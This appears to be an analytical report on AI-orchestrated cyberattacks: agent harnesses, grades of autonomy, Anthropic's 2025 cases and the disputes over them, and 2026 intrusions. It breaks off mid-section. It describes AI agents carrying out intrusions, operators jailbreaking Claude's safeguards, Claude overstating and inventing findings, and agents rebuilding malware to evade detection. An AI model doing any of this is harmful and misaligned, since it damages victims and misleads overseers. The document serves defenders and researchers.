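# AI-orchestrated cyberattacks and the threat to financial systems

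## What is an AI-orchestrated cyberattack?

An AI-orchestrated cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems in which AI agents carry out most of the steps while people choose the targets or approve the key decisions. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It plans, acts, reads the result and acts again. AI developers, security firms and governments have reported attacks of this kind since 2025, and in autumn 2026 India's cyber agency linked such attacks to unauthorised payments at banks and lenders.

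### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders usually begin with reconnaissance, which means choosing a target and studying it from outside. They try to learn which of its machines are reachable from the internet, what software those machines run, and who works there. They are looking for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. They then need an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, for which no fix exists. Many intrusions don't need one, since an attacker can also gain first access through a fake login page that captures an employee's password.

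The first machine an intruder compromises is seldom the one they want. It may be a web server or a clerk's laptop with permission to reach very little, so the intruder looks for credentials, meaning passwords, keys, and the digital tokens that programs use to identify themselves to one another. Stolen credentials let the intruder spread to other machines in the same network, which is called lateral movement. This stage is hard to notice because someone who logs in with a valid password looks much like an employee. Finally, the intruder carries out the goal of the attack, which may be copying data out, encrypting files for ransom, shutting systems down or, at a bank, sending money.

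The standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour is MITRE ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE started in 2013 to document how skilled groups operated inside companies' Windows networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the reason for an action and a technique as the way of performing it. For example, gaining credentials is a tactic, and extracting them from a machine's memory is one technique for this. The October 2026 version lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Older texts count 14 tactics because MITRE split "defense evasion" in April 2026 into two tactics, hiding from the defenders and breaking their tools.

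ATT&CK does not put its tactics in a fixed order, because an intruder's goals change during an attack and the intruder may not use every tactic. The sequence above is closer to an older model, the Cyber Kill Chain, developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin. That sequence is a fair guide to most intrusions, although real intruders return to earlier steps.

### How an AI agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and cannot run commands. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns it into an agent. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, describes how the two work together. The harness sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text in an agreed format that names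 a tool and what to do with it, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task is finished or the harness stops it.

A tool can be almost anything that software can operate, such as a web browser, command line, database or network scanner. An agent can also hand subtasks to other agents, each running its own loop. The controller that coordinates them is called an orchestrator.

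Liu (2026) argues in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* that capability depends on the model and harness together. The paper cites a demonstration in which an iterative loop around the older model GPT-3.5 raised its score on a set of coding tasks from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. A criminal group that can't train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) can therefore still increase its capability by writing a program around someone else's model.

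Hacking also suits the loop. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, points out that an attack proceeds in steps and that each step produces output a machine can read, such as an error message or a system log. An agent can tell at once whether a login worked, while much office work gives no such quick feedback. Still, long sequences give agents many chances to go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, listed typical failures: irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation, and simple errors from which the system could not recover without a person.

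### Three grades of AI involvement

People use "AI attack" for anything from a machine-written scam email to a break-in that no human supervised. This section divides these into three grades. To see how they differ, suppose a criminal group wants to rob Larkfield Savings, an imaginary lender whose customer website runs on outdated software.

In an **AI-assisted attack**, people do the hacking and ask a model for help with single tasks. For example, a member of the group scans Larkfield's website, gets an error message he does not understand and asks a chatbot to explain it. Later he has it write a script to sort stolen passwords. He runs the script and every other command himself, though without the chatbot he would be slower and might get stuck.

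In an **AI-orchestrated attack**, agents carry out most of the steps. The group gives an agent Larkfield's name and a set of tools. The agent scans the site, identifies the outdated software, breaks in, tries the credentials it finds and maps the internal network. Its harness pauses twice for a human decision, once before the break-in and once to choose which database to copy.

In an **autonomous attack**, agents run the whole operation after an initial instruction. The group only tells them to take money from a poorly defended lender. The agents choose Larkfield, break in, find the payment system and send the money out.

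The line between orchestrated and autonomous attacks is less firm than these definitions suggest. A person who approves every request without reading it exercises no judgment over the attack. Someone who spends ten minutes on a two-day operation may make the decision that determines its outcome, so the share of the work that agents did is a poor measure of how much they needed people. An attack's grade can also change partway through. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification by the security company Sophos, notes that an operator may gain first access by hand and then leave the rest to an agent.

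Other classifications divide the scale differently, which makes claims hard to compare. Sophos has a single top category, also named "AI-orchestrated", that includes agents running an operation from end to end. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ranks systems from 0 to 5, partly by whether they can plan, scan, exploit and repair, and warns against mistaking automation for autonomy. The cloud-security company Sysdig uses "agentic threat actor" for an operator whose attack capability comes from an AI agent rather than a human at the keyboard, and reports that AI increasingly conducts attacks from end to end. Months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no report of a general-purpose AI system doing that in the real world. The disagreement is partly due to this gap in time, and probably also to differences in what each counts as end to end.

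ATT&CK does not settle the matter either, because it records an attacker's actions but not who or what decided on them. The list of techniques could be the same for all three versions of the Larkfield robbery. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mapped the activity of 832 banned accounts onto ATT&CK and scored each account for risk. The group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign, which used Claude agents against about 30 organisations, received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built a program to chain the steps together, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. This may be changing, as MITRE's October release added techniques that involve AI.

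### How a bank moves money, and where an intruder could interfere

Breaking into a bank is different from taking money from it. A bank balance is an entry in a ledger, the bank's record of what it owes each customer. If a Larkfield customer pays $2,000 to a builder who also banks at Larkfield, the bank only has to lower the customer's entry and raise the builder's.

If the builder banks elsewhere, the payment takes longer. It starts with a payment instruction, a message that names the payer, the recipient and the amount. The customer may create it in an app, a clerk may type it in, or a company's software may send it through a payment API, an interface that lets one program instruct another to move money. Before approving the payment, Larkfield's systems check that whoever gave the instruction was entitled to, that the account holds enough money, and that nothing about the payment looks like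 fraud. For large sums, a second employee typically has to confirm what the first one entered.

Larkfield now owes the builder's bank $2,000. Settlement pays this debt, usually by moving money between the accounts that the two banks hold at the central bank. Some payment systems settle each payment at once, while others add up a batch and settle only the difference. The next step is reconciliation, in which Larkfield compares its ledger with the records of the payment system and other banks and investigates any mismatches.

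An intruder could interfere at any of these points. The instruction is the most exposed, because anyone holding a clerk's password or the key to a payment API can create a false instruction that looks ordinary. Approval by two people protects against this only while the intruder does not control both accounts and cannot change the limit above which the rule applies. An intruder who can write to the ledger could inflate a balance and withdraw the difference through normal channels. Settlement is harder to attack, since the central bank or another operator runs it on separate systems. These systems are financial market infrastructures, which are shared systems for payments, clearing, settlement or record-keeping on which many firms depend. Disrupting one could do damage well beyond a single bank.

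Reconciliation comes too late to prevent a theft, but banks often discover thefts this way, so a thief has reason to tamper with the records to delay discovery. Where payments settle within seconds and the bank reconciles its books hours later, the money may have passed through several accounts before anyone notices. Aldasoro and colleagues write more generally that disruptions to payment and trading platforms can be hard to detect and undo.

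A thief also needs accounts to receive the money and a way to turn it into cash or cryptocurrency. Much of that work takes place outside the bank's network, and hacking skill alone is not enough to do it.

### Who can see that an AI took part

The model's developer can observe the AI more closely than anyone else involved. When an attacker uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, every request and reply passes through those servers, along with any output the attacker's tools send back. The developer can therefore establish what the attacker wanted, which steps the agent took and how often a person stepped in. Among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software and only 54 had used it for lateral movement, figures that no victim could have produced.

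Still, they have limits. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because enough detail was available, so the proportions may not hold for attackers in general. A request for malicious software does not prove that anyone used the software, and their scoring deliberately counts cases with no known victim. A developer cannot see activity on a competitor's service or on an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) that an attacker runs on his own machines. Developers also have a commercial interest in how capable their models seem and how vigilant their staff seem, and outsiders can rarely check the conversations.

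The victim, by contrast, has the best evidence of what the intruder did but weak evidence of whether AI was involved. A bank's logs can show which accounts the intruder used, which machines he reached and what left the network, and its ledger shows whether money is missing. But a command leaves the same log entry whether a person or an AI agent issued it. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, written for the security company Vectra AI, Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) conclude from Anthropic's data that most attackers' use of AI still takes place on their own machines, where the victim cannot observe it.

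The traces of an attack sometimes suggest that an AI agent carried it out. Sysdig argues that a person pauses to think between steps, leaving gaps in the timeline, while an agent keeps going. Its *AI agent at the wheel* (2026) describes an intruder who got from a compromised programming notebook to an internal database in four moves, and infers that an agent was choosing the actions as it went. Speed alone would not support that inference, since an ordinary script is also fast. Speed combined with adaptation to whatever the intruder finds is better evidence, though still weaker than a record of the model at work. Malicious software leaves direct traces when it contacts a model from inside the victim's network. Sophos cites LameHug, a program aimed at Ukrainian government targets in 2025, which queried a hosted model for its commands and so produced traffic that a defender could spot.

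Investigators occasionally obtain the attacker's own files. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a compromised server that an attacker was using to break into other systems. The server's owner copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, and the files showed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was running most of the attacks. Such files can link a human instruction to the agent's actions and their results, so they are the best evidence for deciding between the three grades. But investigators find them only when an attacker is careless or unlucky, and one server may hold records of only part of an operation.

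Very few cases have evidence from the victim, the AI developer and independent researchers. PacketSafari (2026), a blog on network investigation, describes one such case, a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face published a forensic timeline, the developer OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent study of how the agents behaved. A bank that discovers an unauthorised payment normally has little evidence beyond its own logs. It can often trace the money and the stolen credentials without being able to tell whether a person or an agent was using them.

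## What did Anthropic report in 2025, and how well does it hold up?

The debate over AI-orchestrated attacks began with two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, a criminal stole data and demanded money not to publish it. In the other, GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state spied on companies and governments. The attackers in both cases used Claude Code, so Anthropic had the fullest view of the attacks, and everyone else has had to rely mostly on its description.

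### The extortion case, GTG-2002

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an operation that potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than encrypting them and selling back the key as ransomware gangs usually do.

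Claude Code did work at every stage. It scanned thousands of VPN gateways, the machines staff use to log in to a company's network from outside, and sorted the possible entry points by country and type of technology. During the break-ins it identified the most important servers and extracted credentials. It also wrote malicious software. Afterwards it went through the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes that cited each victim's figures and the regulations the victim might have broken. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, although the report's opening summary mentions some demands above $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

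The criminal's share of the work is harder to establish. The criminal gave Claude a standing file of instructions, with preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic writes that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take. But Anthropic also describes Claude's part in the live break-ins as support and guidance, which sounds more like a person carrying out the break-ins with expert advice.

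Anthropic's later descriptions of GTG-2002 are hard to reconcile. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic wrote that, unlike in GTG-1002, humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Claude did much of the hands-on work and the criminal seems to have steered it fairly closely, so GTG-2002 is probably near the boundary between AI-assisted and AI-orchestrated attacks.

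The August report also includes ransom notes and an analysis of a hacked institution, both of which Anthropic labels as simulated. They illustrate the kind of text Claude produced, but nobody could compare them with what a victim received. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier to flag this kind of activity, and gave technical details to partners.

### The espionage campaign, GTG-1002

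Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The operators had built a framework that split an attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate Claude agents and kept track of the results. It connected the agents to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers also use. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the framework was the hardest part of the system to build and that people had to build it.

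Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the targets and got past Claude's safeguards, and Claude did very little. In the second, reconnaissance, the agents worked almost alone. Working on several targets at once, they catalogued each target's systems, studied how its logins worked and looked for weak points. In one of the successful intrusions, they mapped the complete internal network and identified the databases.

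The third phase was finding a way in. In Anthropic's example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a vulnerability, and writing and testing an exploit. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in, which Claude carried out. In the fourth phase, the agents collected credentials, tried them on other machines and worked out which systems each credential opened. People reviewed the credentials and decided whether to use them on especially sensitive systems.

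Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. In Anthropic's second timed example, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, extracting account records, creating a hidden account so that the attackers could return, and sorting the results by intelligence value. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing this work and approving what to take. The sixth phase was documentation. The agents kept notes throughout, so an operator could resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. Anthropic has evidence suggesting the group also passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

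Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* gives the number as four, or about 13% of the targets. CyberScoop's article opens by saying Anthropic claimed the group breached at least 30 organisations, but 30 was roughly the number it tried to breach. SC Media noted that the low success rate could mean either that the defences worked or that the AI-driven method was limited. Nobody has published a comparison with a skilled human team attacking the same targets, which would be needed to choose between these explanations.

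Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described the detection under oath in December 2025. According to the transcript (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026), an automated system issued an alert within two weeks of the first offensive activity Anthropic could confirm, and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

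Banning the Claude accounts stopped the group from using them, but for victims it had already breached, the ban could not delete any hidden accounts on their servers or recover stolen data. If the group had already passed its access to other teams, only the victims could remove that access, and they may not have known about it until Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham also told Congress that the campaign still needed a person at certain decision points and used no fundamentally new attack techniques. These admissions are fairly credible, since they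 make the campaign look less impressive. But Anthropic has not published an error rate, so it is unclear how much of their time the operators spent checking.

### What the 80–90% figure measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80–90% of the work, but its own accounts differ on what that work includes. The full report applies the figure to "tactical work", meaning the individual steps of the intrusions, and puts the human part at 10–20% of "total effort". Anthropic's shorter summary under the same title (2025) applies it to the campaign. Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks in his written testimony, and to work that had previously required humans in his spoken statement. A share of tasks can be very different from a share of effort, because one task may be a quick login attempt and another a decision that takes an hour.

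The report bases the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it gives no calculation. In the two timed examples, people account for only about 3–5% of the total time if the shorter times in each example are paired with each other, and likewise the longer ones. That is too low to match the estimate, so Anthropic either included other human work or measured something other than time.

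The figure probably leaves out a good deal:

- **Building the framework.** Klein described this as intensive human work, but it took place before the attacks that Anthropic was measuring.
- **Work outside Claude.** If an operator tested a doubtful password by hand or discussed a target with colleagues, Claude's records would not show it.
- **The weight of decisions.** Approving a break-in may take two minutes, and without that approval the attack goes no further.
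- **Results.** The share of steps that an AI carried out is no guide to how many of them worked, and Claude spent some of its effort on findings that turned out to be false.

The number of human decisions is also uncertain. Anthropic estimates in its summary that there were "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", but it uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the attack on a single target. If the estimate applies to each target, people could have made up to 180 decisions across 30 targets, although attacks that failed early would have needed fewer.

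Anthropic also treated the speed of the operation as proof of autonomy. In its summary, it originally claimed thousands of requests per second, but the next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. No person types that fast, so software was still sending the requests, but the rate doesn't show how closely people were watching the results.

Klein and Graham also estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, though Graham called this preliminary. This estimate may be more useful to defenders than the 80–90% figure, because it concerns how many skilled people an attacker can do without. But both numbers come from the same unpublished records. The 80–90% figure is best read as Anthropic's rough estimate of how much of the hands-on intrusion work Claude did after people had built the framework and chosen the targets.

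### Objections to Anthropic's account

Much of the early criticism concerned missing evidence. Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for on their own networks. Anthropic's November report contained none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said this gave defenders nothing to act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist who writes as djnn, who listed what such a report would normally contain, including tool names and a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK, and concluded that little in Anthropic's version was verifiable. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one from October 2025 by the security firm Volexity, which published indicators for a group it believed was using language models.

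Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic left defenders without help, at least for the defenders it chose, but it doesn't help outsiders check the story.

Later disclosures, all from Anthropic, filled some of the gaps. Graham testified about how long detection took and some of the grounds for blaming China. Guru and colleagues reported in 2026 that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, and that its techniques covered 13 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had asked which tasks AI really accelerated, where the model failed and how often people had to step in. Anthropic has answered these questions only in general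 terms.

Critics also said the attack was ordinary. Beaumont said that its techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, argued in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Daniel Card, a security professional quoted by The Stack, complained that attackers already use simple scripts to wreck the many organisations that still have weak passwords and unpatched servers.

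Anthropic conceded the point about tools in its original report, but concluded that if common tools are enough, the ability to coordinate them matters more and other groups could copy the method. In Live Science, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, similarly called the attacks themselves trivial but worried that AI was largely running the sequence.

Card's point can support the same worry, because a bank with an unpatched server is exposed to simple attacks and becomes more exposed if attackers need fewer people to carry them out. Mitrokotsa's objection is harder to answer. To show that Claude added something, Anthropic would have to compare the campaign with one run by equally skilled people using good conventional automation, and it has not done this.

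The doubts about autonomy were partly a reaction to Anthropic's wording. The company described GTG-1002 as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but its report also describes people choosing targets, approving break-ins and deciding what to steal. Mitrokotsa called this "a hybrid model" and found the 90% figure hard to believe. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but probably overstated. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". In its press release for the congressional hearing, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

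On the available evidence, GTG-1002 was AI-orchestrated but clearly not autonomous. It is less clear whether the human approvals were necessary. Graham said that the attack "fundamentally required" a human operator at several points, but the operators had designed their framework to stop for approval. They may not have trusted Claude to continue alone, or they may have wanted control over a sensitive operation.

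Some outside evidence supports the claim that agents could do this kind of work. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The attacker's files that OALABS Research later examined also showed Claude Code running most of a set of intrusions. These cases make Anthropic's account more believable, but they do not confirm what happened in GTG-1002. Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations, including, according to CyberScoop, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. This is weak corroboration because Anthropic also wrote the disputed report.

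Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed that one of the company's models could find complex vulnerabilities in source code. The researcher Sean Heelan then showed that the model had apparently invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix.

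Anthropic has interests at stake. Its November report recommends AI for defence, which is a product it sells, and Graham used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. But the report also shows spies getting past the safeguards on Anthropic's own product, and Graham told Congress that the company took up to two weeks to notice. Both details reflect badly on Anthropic. The three immediate steps that Graham proposed to Congress were government testing of models, more sharing of threat information, and better tools for defenders, none of which was a restriction on open models. LeCun had an interest too, as his employer had released open-weight models. A commercial motive is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that Anthropic's account is false.

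Researchers also dispute who was responsible. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could run a private one that the company couldn't monitor. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice, as a message to Washington. The pseudonymous researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic at all if China was doing so well in AI.

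Graham said the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. He based the attribution on the hidden network the group used to reach Claude, its choice of targets, and working hours that matched a Chinese office day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. The working hours are weak evidence, since anyone could imitate them. Klein said Anthropic had further evidence it could not disclose. The attribution is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. Saade's theory that the group meant to send a message has even less support, because nothing published shows that the group wanted to be caught.

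MITRE has since catalogued the operation in ATT&CK as the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign". It attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus espionage actor" and lists about two dozen techniques, including scanning for vulnerabilities and logging in with stolen credentials. The entry provides the kind of mapping that djnn had found missing and gives defenders a common reference. But MITRE credits almost every technique to Anthropic's report, so the entry is not independent confirmation. Most of the techniques are familiar, which supports Beaumont's view that defenders already had ways to detect them.

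### The financial targets

Both operations reached into the financial sector, although Anthropic gives few details. In GTG-2002, Claude extracted data from organisations that included a financial institution. The data stolen across all victims included bank account details and social security numbers. One simulated document in the August report, about a "government financial institution", lists making financial transactions among the things the attacker's access would allow. Because the document is an illustration, it cannot show that the criminal had such access, and Anthropic does not describe any attempt to use it.

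Anthropic says only that GTG-1002's initial targets included financial institutions. It does not give their number, names, countries or type. The successful intrusions it describes were at major technology corporations and government agencies. Guru and colleagues later added that the group had compromised "critical infrastructure", which in American usage includes financial services. A financial firm could therefore be among the handful of victims, but nothing published identifies one.

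The group aimed to gather intelligence, and a spy may want a bank's customer records without wanting its money. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes a false payment instruction or an altered ledger.

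## How autonomous were the attacks reported in 2026?

The cases from 2026 range from an attacker who mostly asked chatbots for plans and scripts to an agent that picked its own targets after a single instruction. Several are easier to examine than GTG-1002 because the attackers left their own files where investigators could read them. The amount of work that agents did alone was a poor guide to the damage they caused.

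### The FortiGate firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control traffic between a company's network and the internet, in over 55 countries. The main account is AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Amazon's investigators found attack plans, victims' settings and the source code of custom tools that the attacker had left on a public server. They suspect the attacker was an individual or a small group looking for money.

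The attacker used scanning tools to find firewalls whose management page was open to the internet and to try commonly reused passwords on them. This worked where a password alone was enough to log in, so the attacker did not need a flaw in the firewalls' software. The attacker also used at least two commercial AI models to write scripts, plan attacks step by step and suggest ways to get further into particular networks. Once, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines.

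Most of this was AI-assisted. The scanning that made the campaign so large was ordinary automation, even if a model had written much of the code. Separate research on the same server suggests that parts of the operation were more autonomous. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reports that one program sent data from live intrusions to Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which returned plans and ranked the targets. codexcg.pages.dev (2026), summarising the security blog Cyber and Ramen, adds that the attacker had sometimes set up Claude Code to run hacking tools without approval for each command. Those settings don't show how often Claude Code used that permission.

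The attacker copied the complete database of staff credentials at several organisations and went after their backup servers, which AWS considers possible preparation for ransomware. But the attacker's own notes show that many attempts failed because the targets had patched the software, closed the necessary ports, or used a version of the operating system without the flaw. The models' commands were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt when a network differed from the plan, and moved on to easier targets.

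### Nine Mexican government agencies

A single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit Security investigated the case and published its full report on 10 April (VPN Central, *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, 2026). The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so that figure can't be a count of individuals.

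Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) describes a mix of manual techniques and AI-assisted automation. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands on victims' machines. This percentage is easier to interpret than Anthropic's 80–90% for GTG-1002 because it counts only commands. Both figures give trivial and decisive steps the same weight.

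The best example of an agent using its own judgment comes from a water utility intrusion that the industrial security firm Dragos investigated separately. Dragos reports, in a passage quoted in ai-era.pages.dev's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, that Claude "independently identified" the importance of the network controlling the physical plant and looked for a way into it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes a more modest role for the AI, saying that the attackers used models to troubleshoot problems. Both descriptions may be accurate for different parts of the seven-week campaign, which probably alternated between AI-assisted and AI-orchestrated work.

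Gambit is the main source, and some details remain disputed. Dataconomy reports that Mexican agencies gave conflicting statements about the extent of the breach, and that OpenAI said its tools refused the attacker's requests. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with Gambit's finding that GPT-4.1 analysed stolen data, unless the model refused only some requests. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* gives an earlier count of ten agencies and a financial institution. The later count of nine covers only government bodies, so it doesn't show whether a financial firm was among the victims.

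### The Marimo intrusion

On 10 May 2026, an intruder used a known vulnerability to break into a server running Marimo, a programming notebook that analysts use to write and run code through a web page. The intruder found cloud credentials on the server and used them to fetch a login key from the victim's online store of secrets. The intruder then used the key to log in to a gateway server and copied an internal database from there. The work on the gateway took 113 seconds.

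Sysdig attributes only the steps after the break-in to an AI agent. Its researchers had a record of the commands but not of any model, so they looked for signs that something was composing the commands as it went. They found a stray note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do." The commands also marked off and shortened their output in ways that would help a program read it, and reused passwords and file names that had appeared moments earlier.

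The intruder requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds before copying one named "credential", so it may have read the name in that list. This weakens Sysdig's argument that the intruder guessed the name from a model's general knowledge, which Sysdig based on the fact that nothing on the gateway identified the application that used the database. Choosing from a fresh list would still suggest an agent more than a fixed script, so Sysdig's overall conclusion is reasonable.

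The timing suggests that a person may have taken part. Sysdig says the whole attack took under an hour, but its timeline covers almost 69 minutes. The timeline lists no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the Marimo session and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. Sysdig thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another, which either an agent or a person could have done. It is not known who chose the server, or why.

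Sysdig is the only source for this account, and it does not name the victim or say whether the server belonged to a customer or was a decoy set up to attract intruders. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a second Sysdig case, from 29 May, in which an agent entered through the same Marimo flaw and broke out of the notebook's isolated environment.

### The intrusions in Anthropic's September report

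In September 2026, Anthropic described operations it had shut down since December 2025. It chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are not typical of how criminals use AI. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In the intrusion cases, Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

In GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, a person made each targeting decision, and Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through networks under that person's direction. With less supervision, agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and rebuilt it if they did, while scheduled jobs kept stolen access working. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Microsoft had already described in July how the group attacked hotel guests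 through WiFi, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

The Chinese-speaking operators of GTG-10007, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and the system continued searching for vulnerabilities while the operators were away. It tested exploits on copies of security products in a lab, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators mostly developed the system, reviewed its output and took part in intrusions once there was a way in. They stole student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

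Anthropic places three other operations at the most autonomous end of its scale, with agents working against several victims for hours or days:

- **GTG-50014** was a set of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money. After breaching a software provider, one of them extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours the attackers also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 companies, and agents did nearly all the work.
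- **GTG-50029** was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, which worked against at least four sites.
- **GTG-50020** was a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, after stealing credentials from one AI vendor. Agents looked for flaws in websites and tried to exploit them without supervision. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it.

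Even in these cases, people generally chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them, so the operations were AI-orchestrated rather than fully autonomous. An operator in GTG-50014 might set a broad goal, such as using a credential to find valuable data, without understanding the victim's network. This supervision was much looser than the approvals in GTG-1002. But Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found.

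This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, which critics had said were missing from its November 2025 report. But outsiders cannot use them to determine which decisions the attackers made and which they left to Claude. Evidence on that question still comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

### The Taiwanese government

The attack on Taiwan's government in the first four days of July 2026 is the strongest public case of agents doing real damage with little supervision. The Israeli security firm Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' working files. The firm described a system that combined Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, two open-source programs for running AI agents, and launched 12 waves of attacks with up to eight agents at once.

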